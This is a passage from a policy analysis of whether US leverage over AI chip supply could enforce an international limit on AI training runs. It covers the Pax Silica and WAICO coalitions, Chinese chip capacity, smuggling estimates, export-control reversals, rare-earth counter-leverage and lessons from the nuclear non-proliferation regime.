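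Most countries are less restricted under these measures than they would have been under the cap, but they find it harder to know what will keep their chip supply open. By July 2026 Washington had relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline published alongside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If Washington relaxed the curbs because of that support, other buyers could reasonably conclude that it might also withhold chips for reasons unrelated to AI.

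### Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative

Countries can now choose between two organisations or join both. Pax Silica is an American-led coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
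|---|---|---|
| Launch | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Size | 25 signatories in August 2026 | 38 founding members |
| Some developing and Gulf members | India, the Philippines, Qatar, UAE | Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Tanzania, Vietnam |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| Purpose | Trusted supply chains and investment | Cooperation, technical standards, wider access to AI |

#### Who belongs

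Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch, and none was a large developing country. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

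China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that representatives of 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. It names ministers and officials from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries also signed, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

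Accounts differ on whether the 29 signatories include China. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists China separately. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. China, 29 others and these eight make 38, the total a Chinese spokesman gives in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. He also said China was the first to ratify.

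No G7 or EU country was among the first signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India also stayed out. None of the countries named above belongs to both organisations, but the membership totals include others, some of which may.

#### What members have promised

Members of Pax Silica make few enforceable commitments. Bean notes that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and he finds few tangible results so far. Members get "concierge" help buying American AI products, but the Atlantic Council found that foreign companies apparently could not join the consortiums that sell American AI packages abroad.

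The AI Opportunity Statement might even conflict with a limit on training runs, which would be among the strictest forms of AI regulation. Its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Ten members went further on 15 November, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces part of the declaration, which reaffirms "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect technology and infrastructure. Under that wording, each government enforces its own rules, so India has not agreed that BIS may give orders to Indian companies. The Philippines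 did not sign, but the State Department held the ceremony at a "Founders Retreat" and may not have invited every member.

WAICO's legal form is stronger, since its members sign a treaty that they must then approve at home. Russia's government has approved it, with effect from 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. WAICO's tasks are modest, though. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists common technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source AI. None of these involves limiting training, inspecting data centres or withholding chips.

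### What a signature proves

India's membership of Pax Silica shows that American leadership alone does not keep India away. But the arrangement India joined had no training limit and no penalties, and India can leave it without losing much. Its membership therefore does not show that India would let Washington cut off an Indian company, or that it would vote to cut off someone else.

Staying out can be just as misleading, because a government can avoid an American-branded coalition and still cooperate on the controls that matter. The Netherlands had controlled exports of ASML's machines for years, but earlier in 2026 it was still declining American requests to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, according to the Atlantic Council.

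Joining WAICO is weak evidence that a country rejects the United States. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela had all faced American sanctions, so they risked little by signing. Brazil and Indonesia still want American investment. Bean writes that an American project to modernise ports and customs, which starts in Panama, may include Indonesia in its second phase, although Indonesia is not in Pax Silica. The project's data could help enforce export controls on chips, so Indonesia, a founder of the Chinese organisation, might help to track American chips.

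India's absence from WAICO may have more to do with its long rivalry with China than with any view of American power. Countries can join or refuse for several different reasons, so counting members cannot settle the argument about legitimacy.

Joining Pax Silica has not guaranteed access to chips. Singapore was a founder and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but four days later BIS published its rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips going there. The same rule covers Brazil and Indonesia, which are in WAICO, so BIS does not seem to have chosen countries by which group they belong to. It may well have had good reasons, such as blocking smuggling routes. But a government deciding whether to join an American-enforced agreement would notice that a founding member of the American coalition got no exemption.

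### Voting against coercion and buying chips

At the UN, developing countries regularly condemn "unilateral coercive measures", roughly economic penalties that one state imposes on another without UN approval. In June 2025 the General Assembly created an annual day against them by 116 votes to 51, with 6 abstentions. Most of the votes against came from Western governments and their allies, many of which impose sanctions themselves.

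The annual vote on the American embargo of Cuba is closer to the chip question because the embargo also puts pressure on foreign companies. In October 2024, 187 states voted to end it, the United States and Israel voted against, and Moldova abstained. A year later, after American diplomats had lobbied against the resolution, the vote was 165 to 7, with Costa Rica, Ecuador, Morocco and nine European states abstaining. American pressure can change some votes, but most developing countries still voted against the embargo.

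India voted to end the embargo and then joined Pax Silica. There is no contradiction, because the two choices have very different costs:

- A vote commits a government to nothing. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the embargo has survived more than thirty years of them.
- A state that votes with 164 others is safe in the crowd, since Washington can hardly punish them all. A state that refuses American chips bears the whole loss itself.
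- The vote is over in a morning. A country without chips goes without data centres for as long as it refuses, and the companies that wanted to build them go elsewhere.

The votes do show which arguments are popular, so under the override design, a government that wanted to keep trading with a violator could call the American order a unilateral coercive measure and expect sympathy.

Public opinion gives the critics some support. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. An agreement enforced by the United States would therefore start without the trust of most people in a typical country,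 though one enforced by China would have even less. Pew did not ask about chip cut-offs or treaties, and governments sign many agreements that receive little public attention.

### Dominance or access?

If perceived dominance keeps developing countries away, we should see their governments turn down useful offers because the United States controls the terms. If these countries join whichever arrangements offer access and investment, we should see them complain about American control but accept the offers anyway.

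India, Singapore and the UAE objected to the Diffusion Rule in 2025, and all three had joined Pax Silica by early 2026. The United States was no less dominant by then, but its offer had changed. The Diffusion Rule limited the chips they could buy, while Pax Silica offered help buying them. This favours the second explanation. However, the United States also treated them with more respect, inviting them to join as partners instead of ranking them, so we cannot tell which change mattered more.

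The G42 deal is clearer evidence because the UAE had to give something up. G42, an Emirati company, cut its Chinese ties to get Nvidia chips, and the UAE later signed two American declarations. Belfield expected the UAE to resent a Secure Chips Agreement. It still might, but resentment has not stopped it from accepting strict terms when offered enough chips.

#### What China can offer

Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) argue in *The Other AI Race* that whoever arrives with infrastructure, suitable applications and finance will win in much of the world. In Southeast Asia, they report, Chinese cloud companies usually charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. Chinese state banks lend with few explicit conditions. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models handle 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4, though Lu and Winter-Levy suspect that some of the gap is marketing.

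Ng and Chan report that in July 2026 Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. These offers may be worth more to a country that buys few advanced chips than a place in an American supply-chain coalition.

However, access and autonomy partly overlap as motives. Lu and Winter-Levy also find that many governments want data centres on their own soil, partly to keep control of their data, and that Chinese companies are often more willing to build them there. A government that chooses a Chinese data centre may be seeking some independence from Washington as well as cheaper service.

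A developing country that relied on Chinese AI instead would be exchanging one dependence for another. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, one analyst expects Chinese models and standards to tie developing countries more closely to China. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, however, says China's concern about the digital divide is genuine.

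#### Large importers, hedgers and states with little computing power

A large chip importer such as the UAE would probably care more about whether complying protected its chip supply than about which government enforced the agreement.

Brazil and Indonesia want advanced data centres, but they also have close economic ties with China. Lu and Winter-Levy warn that if Washington insists on partners free of Chinese technology, it may have to settle for smaller states such as Costa Rica and Uruguay. A training limit does not require countries to break with China. Indonesia could keep its Huawei telecoms equipment and its seat in WAICO while inspectors checked its largest data centres. If Washington used the agreement to press for more than the limit and inspections, Indonesia would have a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

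Laos, Togo and Dominica buy few AI chips, so a threat could drive them away, as it drove away the light importer in the earlier example. The claim that American dominance discourages participation is most plausible for these countries, whose data centres matter least to a training limit. Lu and Winter-Levy cite data showing almost no AI computing hubs in Africa or Latin America.

The United States can still put pressure on these states. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own 59 per cent of the world's very large data centre capacity, according to Lu and Winter-Levy, and a country without its own chips has to rent computing power. If an agreement's penalties extended to rented computing power, as American licensing now does, a government that had never imported an AI chip could lose the services its hospitals and ministries use. The threat would then matter more to small states, but they could not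 break the training limit even if they wanted to.

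## How much the chip leverage can force, and for how long

American leverage over chips matters most for China, because countries that import few chips could not break a training limit anyway. A cut-off deters China only if it would do serious damage, Washington would impose and maintain it, and Chinese factories could not soon replace the missing chips.

### How far Chinese chips lag

*Geopolitics of AI*, a summary page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. The figures are in H100-equivalents, which analysts use to compare chips of different strength. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 processor, first sold in 2022.

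China's total stock is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from a count of chips and rented Western computing power, and about 2.8 million from an estimate of the work Chinese companies do with them. The close match is weak evidence for either figure, because the second comes from someone who already knew the first and admits to a lot of guessing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

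The gap in new production is much wider than the gap in existing chips. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2028 | About 1 million, with Chinese-made memory only | Nearly 100 million |

Median estimates put Huawei's share at under 4 per cent in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028. The high end of Epoch AI's range for 2026 is only 6 per cent.

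For now, memory limits China's output of AI chips more than processors do. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of this memory before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and half use a slower type of memory. By contrast, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced lines could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they made nothing else.

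Lithography will matter more once Chinese memory production grows. Without EUV machines, SMIC is unlikely to get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

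#### Example: a forbidden training run on chips China already has

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

- 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days.
- Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It would reach the limit in about nine hours.
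- If immature software held Horinger to 10 per cent of peak speed, the run would take about a day and a half.

A cut-off therefore couldn't stop China from breaking a limit set this low, but it would make China fall behind in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at that rate and China added no computing power, its share would fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent after one year and under 2 per cent after two. Chinese production would slow the fall, though not by much at Huawei's present output.

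Better algorithms could partly make up for lost access to chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint because developers keep getting more out of the same hardware. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. But according to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Efficient developers still want good chips, and they can do even more with a larger supply.

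### Smuggling

The United States has banned sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but many have arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

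Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI approaches the number from both ends of the trade:

1. **Chips that left legal channels.** Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left for China. Epoch AI reduces this for false or exaggerated allegations and then scales it up for cases nobody caught. Its central guess is that investigators detected about a quarter of the total, a figure it bases partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median of 530,000.
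2. **Chips on sale in China.** Reporters have interviewed dealers, seen contracts and photographed the goods. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, and adds something for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000.

It then averages the two, with more weight on the first.

The estimate of how many chips are smuggled depends most on a guess about the detection rate. If investigators caught 25 per cent of the trade, the total is four times what they found, and if they caught 10 per cent, it is ten times. Epoch AI considers rates as low as 10 per cent, and gives the upper end as 80 per cent in one place and 60 in another. Two alleged schemes also account for about nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.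 Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a lower but overlapping estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. Customs records provide a separate clue. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

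Smuggling on this scale wouldn't let China match American computing power, but it could easily supply a forbidden training run. It also makes a secret run harder to find, because a registry of legally sold chips would list the smuggled ones in the wrong place. American enforcement also can't reach part of the trade, because selling these chips inside China breaks no Chinese law. China could outlaw those sales if it joined an agreement, though a government that had decided to cheat would not.

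### The H20 and the H200

US policy on legal chip sales has changed direction several times in under two years. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits of the 2023 controls, and the H200 is a more powerful chip from the same generation.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Smugglers move over $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to the Financial Times |
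| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | China restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 | BIS replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026 |
| May 2026 | About ten companies have clearance for up to 75,000 chips each | No deliveries so far |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting out advanced chips abroad | Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China |

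Under the January rule, Nvidia could send China no more than half the quantity it sold to American customers, the chips had to pass tests in the United States, and Washington collected a 25 per cent tariff on them in transit, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Even so, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a million of them would have exceeded Huawei's entire output for 2026.

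China took few of the H200 chips that the US cleared for sale. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in May that Chinese companies had held back after guidance from Beijing. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason when she announced the halt on 17 November.

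#### Why a control that can be traded makes a weak penalty

The H20 decision was apparently part of a bargain. According to SemiAnalysis, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked the renewed sales to China resuming rare-earth shipments. China dominates the production of these metals, which are used in strong magnets. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had warned that Washington might give away a strategic technology for minor concessions, such as larger soybean purchases.

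A treaty penalty has to start because of a violation and end when the violation ends. If Washington will lift a cut-off in return for rare earths, the cut-off can end while the forbidden training continues, and a state that has something Washington wants can plan to bargain its way out. In the earlier example, a state that expected Washington to act on 90 per cent of detected violations complied because its expected loss of 54 exceeded its gain of 40. If it also sees a one-in-three chance that Washington would trade the cut-off away before it did much harm, the expected loss falls to 36, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats.

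The same habit weakens assurance, because a government that complies may still lose its chips in a quarrel over tariffs.

Defenders can fairly reply that the H20 controls were not a treaty penalty and that Washington had promised nobody it would keep them. An agreement with written conditions for lifting a cut-off might produce steadier behaviour, but the same officials would run it under the same pressure from companies and trade negotiators.

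Cutting off Chinese customers currently costs Nvidia less because chips are in short supply. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could take $44 billion to $62 billion off Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year, but Kress said they would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders from other customers. If supply caught up with demand, losing Chinese customers would reduce Nvidia's revenue. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) points out that competitors in other countries, including Japan, South Korea and China itself, could pick up the lost sales if Washington did not use the FDPR.

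### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

By late 2025, some American officials seem to have concluded that selling China the H200 while holding back newer chips would slow its push for independence from American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Sales figures fit that view. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, as Chinese companies look for alternatives to Nvidia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

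Controls can also improve Huawei's chips. Much of Nvidia's advantage is in its software, which it improves as demanding customers find faults. According to Epoch AI, the controls push more of Chinese laboratories' work onto Huawei's chips, so they find faults in Huawei's products instead. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun, because the laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

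Beijing wanted its own chips before Washington restricted chip exports. Its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, and a national fund worth around $138 billion now invests in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production had been in progress for years before the AI boom.

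The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test of whether US controls are the main cause of China's shift to domestic chips. Washington loosened its control on the H200, and Beijing kept the chips out to reduce its dependence on American technology. If the controls were the main cause, loosening them should have slowed the shift. But Beijing had already seen Washington cut off and restore the H20 within four months, so its refusal could itself be a result of the controls. The evidence doesn't show whether Beijing would have made the same choice if it had never faced them.

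Until about 2030, US chip controls probably slow Chinese chip production more than they stimulate it, so the disagreement over their net effect matters less for the next few years than it seems to. The controls raise Chinese demand for Chinese chips, but Huawei is short of memory now and will later be short of advanced lithography, and extra orders can't quickly fix either shortage. After 2030, the factories and engineers that the extra demand has paid for could mean that the controls stimulate production more than they slow it.

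#### A route around the lithography limit

Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. It plans to introduce a folded phone chip in 2026 and its first folded AI chip in 2030. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they run hotter and are more likely to contain a fault. Epoch AI calculates that, at a defect rate that would leave 70 per cent of phone chips working, only about 1 per cent of stacks made from full-size AI processors would work.

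China can still import most of the machines that join the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. Closing this route would require new controls on more European toolmakers, imposed either with their governments' consent or through another American override.

#### When could China do without foreign chips?

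Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The analyst firm Futurum is much more bullish, predicting in *Escape Velocity* that Chinese AI processors will stop depending on foreign technology in 2027 or 2028, and advanced memory in 2028. As evidence, Futurum cites Huawei's revenue from AI processors, which it estimates at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the $7.5 billion reported for the whole year, because it would mean that almost two-thirds of the revenue came in the final three months. Epoch AI also publishes its calculations in more detail, so its forecast deserves more weight.

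But a large domestic chip supply would make China much less vulnerable to a cut-off, even if China didn't match Nvidia's output and its rivals had far more chips. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's output, but more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

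### China's counter-leverage

China can respond to a chip cut-off by cutting off its own exports. It refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also makes roughly half of all printed circuit boards, which hold a device's chips. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that losing Chinese boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors.

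Beijing used this leverage in 2025. It put export controls on seven rare earths in April and widened them in October to cover products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. After he and Xi met in Busan at the end of October, China suspended that month's measures for a year.

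That suspension now runs on short extensions:

- **10 January 2027:** the trade truce expires, and so does China's suspension of the October controls. The American suspension of its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies ends on the same day.
- **27 January 2027:** China's suspension of an older ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States ends.

China's ordinary licensing and its ban on sales to American military users stay in force throughout the suspension, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund explained in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

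The matching January deadline shows how an American chip control can become part of a trade bargain. If Washington cut China off for breaking a training limit, Beijing could stop exporting rare earths, and American carmakers and arms manufacturers would soon be asking the White House to settle. Yet that threat did not stop Washington from restricting rented computing power in November. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, but eight days after Washington announced the rule, the ministry extended the suspension on gallium and the other materials. Beijing may be saving its strongest response for a bigger provocation, such as a full cut-off.

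### What this does to the compliance condition

The evidence bears on each term of the compliance condition, in which detection, penalty and loss together have to outweigh the gain from cheating:

| Term | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | Perhaps a third of China's AI computing power came in through smugglers, outside any registry | Lower |
| Chance that the penalty follows | Reversals on the H20 and H200; Chinese control of rare earths | Lower |
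| | Other customers are waiting for the same chips | Higher, while the shortage lasts |
| Loss from a cut-off | Huawei makes under 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power | High now |
| | Chinese memory production grows; existing chips keep running | Falls with time |
| Gain from cheating | Better algorithms get more from the same chips | Higher |

Because the terms multiply, doubts about Washington's resolve also shorten how long the chips are useful as a threat. Suppose again that inspectors detect 60 per cent of violations and that a cheater gains 40. The loss from a cut-off starts at 100 and falls by 8 a year as domestic production grows, a rate chosen only for illustration.

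| Chance that the penalty follows | Smallest loss that deters | How long the threat works |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74 | A little over three years |
| 80% | 83 | About two years |
| 70% | 95 | About seven months |

Chinese industry develops at the same pace in every row, but a less reliable enforcer's leverage loses most of its useful life. By the same logic, making a penalty more certain, for example through an automatic trigger or a law that stops officials from trading it away, would make the leverage last longer, which new export controls might not do.

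### How long the leverage could last

A reasonable central guess is that the threat of a cut-off stays serious for China until about 2030. It should be strongest up to 2028, while Chinese companies are short of memory. If Futurum is right, it could fade as early as 2027 or 2028. It could last well into the 2030s if stacking fails on large chips and Chinese lithography machines arrive late. The MATCH Act's ban on servicing might prolong the threat by wearing down China's existing factories.

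The politics are harder to forecast. A deal at the G20 in December, or a collapse of the truce on 10 January, could within weeks change what Washington is willing to withhold, and estimates of chip production don't account for that.

Countries without a chip industry, such as the UAE, Brazil and India, will probably depend on American-controlled supply for longer than China will. Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, so it has few chips to sell abroad. Once it has a surplus, US leverage over those countries would weaken too, perhaps suddenly, because a buyer would need only one willing supplier.

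Negotiating and ratifying an agreement would also use up some of this time. If that took two years, the agreement would start around the end of 2028, leaving perhaps two years in which a cut-off could still seriously harm China.

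## What happened to earlier regimes backed by one power's economic pressure

Two years is very little time to build a regime. China joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) 24 years after it opened for signature, and it took 22 years for every state to join the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Economic pressure backed both regimes. The United States has also applied such pressure alone, against tax evasion from 2010 and against Iran from 2018.

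The table asks the same five questions of each case.

| | Nuclear non-proliferation | Montreal Protocol | Tax reporting | Iran after 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applied the pressure? | Mainly the United States, under its own laws | All members, under the treaty | The United States | The United States |
| Had states agreed the rule first? | Yes, in 1968 | Yes, and the penalty with it | No, a shared standard followed in 2014 | Yes, but Washington had left the agreement |
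| Who joined? | Almost every state, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Every state by 2009 | Over 100 jurisdictions | Few governments at first, but most large Western companies obeyed |
| Did compliance last? | Mostly; North Korea left | Yes, with some breaches | Yes | Companies kept obeying, but Iran broke the nuclear limits |
| Did the rule bind the enforcer? | Partly; it kept its weapons | Yes | No | No |

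### Nuclear non-proliferation

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives its members unequal duties. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs, but must pursue negotiations on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire one and accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the text together, so the two main rivals of the time supported the rules before either punished anyone for breaking them.

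The penalties came later, in 1976 and 1977, when Congress passed laws threatening to end aid to countries that traded in equipment for making nuclear bomb material without meeting American conditions. Most of the sanctions that followed failed to stop a weapons programme, which makes the policy look useless.

#### Why successful threats are hard to see

Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this record understates how well the threat of sanctions works. A government considers the risk of sanctions before it starts a nuclear weapons programme. If it depends heavily on the United States and believes the threat, it never starts one, so it is never sanctioned. The governments that go ahead have little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions fall mainly on the states they are least likely to influence.

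Looking only at the sanctions that the US imposed can understate how well the threat of sanctions works. Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on American trade or protection and drop the idea because of the threat. The other two do not, and continue despite sanctions. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find two failures out of two and miss the eight governments that the threat stopped.

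Miller tested the argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions episodes, and histories of individual programmes. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014), the thesis from the same project, reports that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy existed. Miller attributes most of the decline in new programmes to this deterrence. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from about the time he finished the thesis.

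He also finds that a threat can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Taiwan is one of his cases. South Korea also gave up a programme it had begun.

Other explanations are possible. A country that depends on the United States often has an American promise of defence, and so has less need for a bomb. The timing supports Miller, because many of these alliances were older than the sanctions laws, while the drop in nuclear programmes came after the laws. But the NPT was gaining members in the same years, and statistics on a few dozen programmes cannot cleanly separate its influence from that of sanctions. Julia MacDonald, a reviewer in a roundtable published by the ISSF, an academic forum on international security, still found Miller's case for the role of sanctions convincing.

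Pakistan's nuclear programme shows the risk of relying on one enforcer. Washington cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's uranium enrichment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Congress waived the penalty. By the time Washington cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb. The United States made a similar choice in 2025 when it let H20 chips go to China during a quarrel over rare earths. In both cases, it relaxed a restriction because another interest was more urgent.

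Miller (2019) recommends that Washington make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and stop withholding it until a country changes its behaviour in unrelated disputes. Otherwise, he thinks, sanctions will lose their value against proliferation.

#### How states came to sign

Besides deterring bomb programmes, somebody had to persuade most of the world to accept a treaty that gave five states a higher status than the rest. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (Gibbons 2022) argues that most states adhere to the regime because of decades of laborious American diplomacy. According to the summary in NTI's *Rebecca Davis Gibbons*, the United States, as the strongest country of the nuclear age, had many ways to persuade others, and it kept using them each time the regime added a new agreement.

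Her method differs from Miller's. In the review *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, Shaw (2022) writes that the book explains adherence through theories of how material power shapes the international order. A history of this kind can show what American officials did and how governments responded. But a country with no nuclear ambitions gave up very little by signing, and the history is less able to show how many governments would have signed anyway.

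Defenders of American enforcement can take encouragement from both books, since American power was central to a regime that nearly every state accepted. But Gibbons describes American diplomats slowly persuading one government after another, which an export office that writes directly to foreign companies does not do. The diplomats were also asking governments to join a treaty that already existed and that Moscow supported too.

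#### Inequality and the states that stayed out

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons. India objected to the unequal treatment itself, which one of its foreign ministers called nuclear apartheid. China also once denounced the treaty as discriminatory, although it would have been one of the five members allowed to keep nuclear weapons. It joined only in 1992, the same year as France.

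American exceptions have deepened the complaint. In 2008, at US urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India gained much of the access to nuclear technology that other countries had received in return for agreeing not to build nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all countries, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

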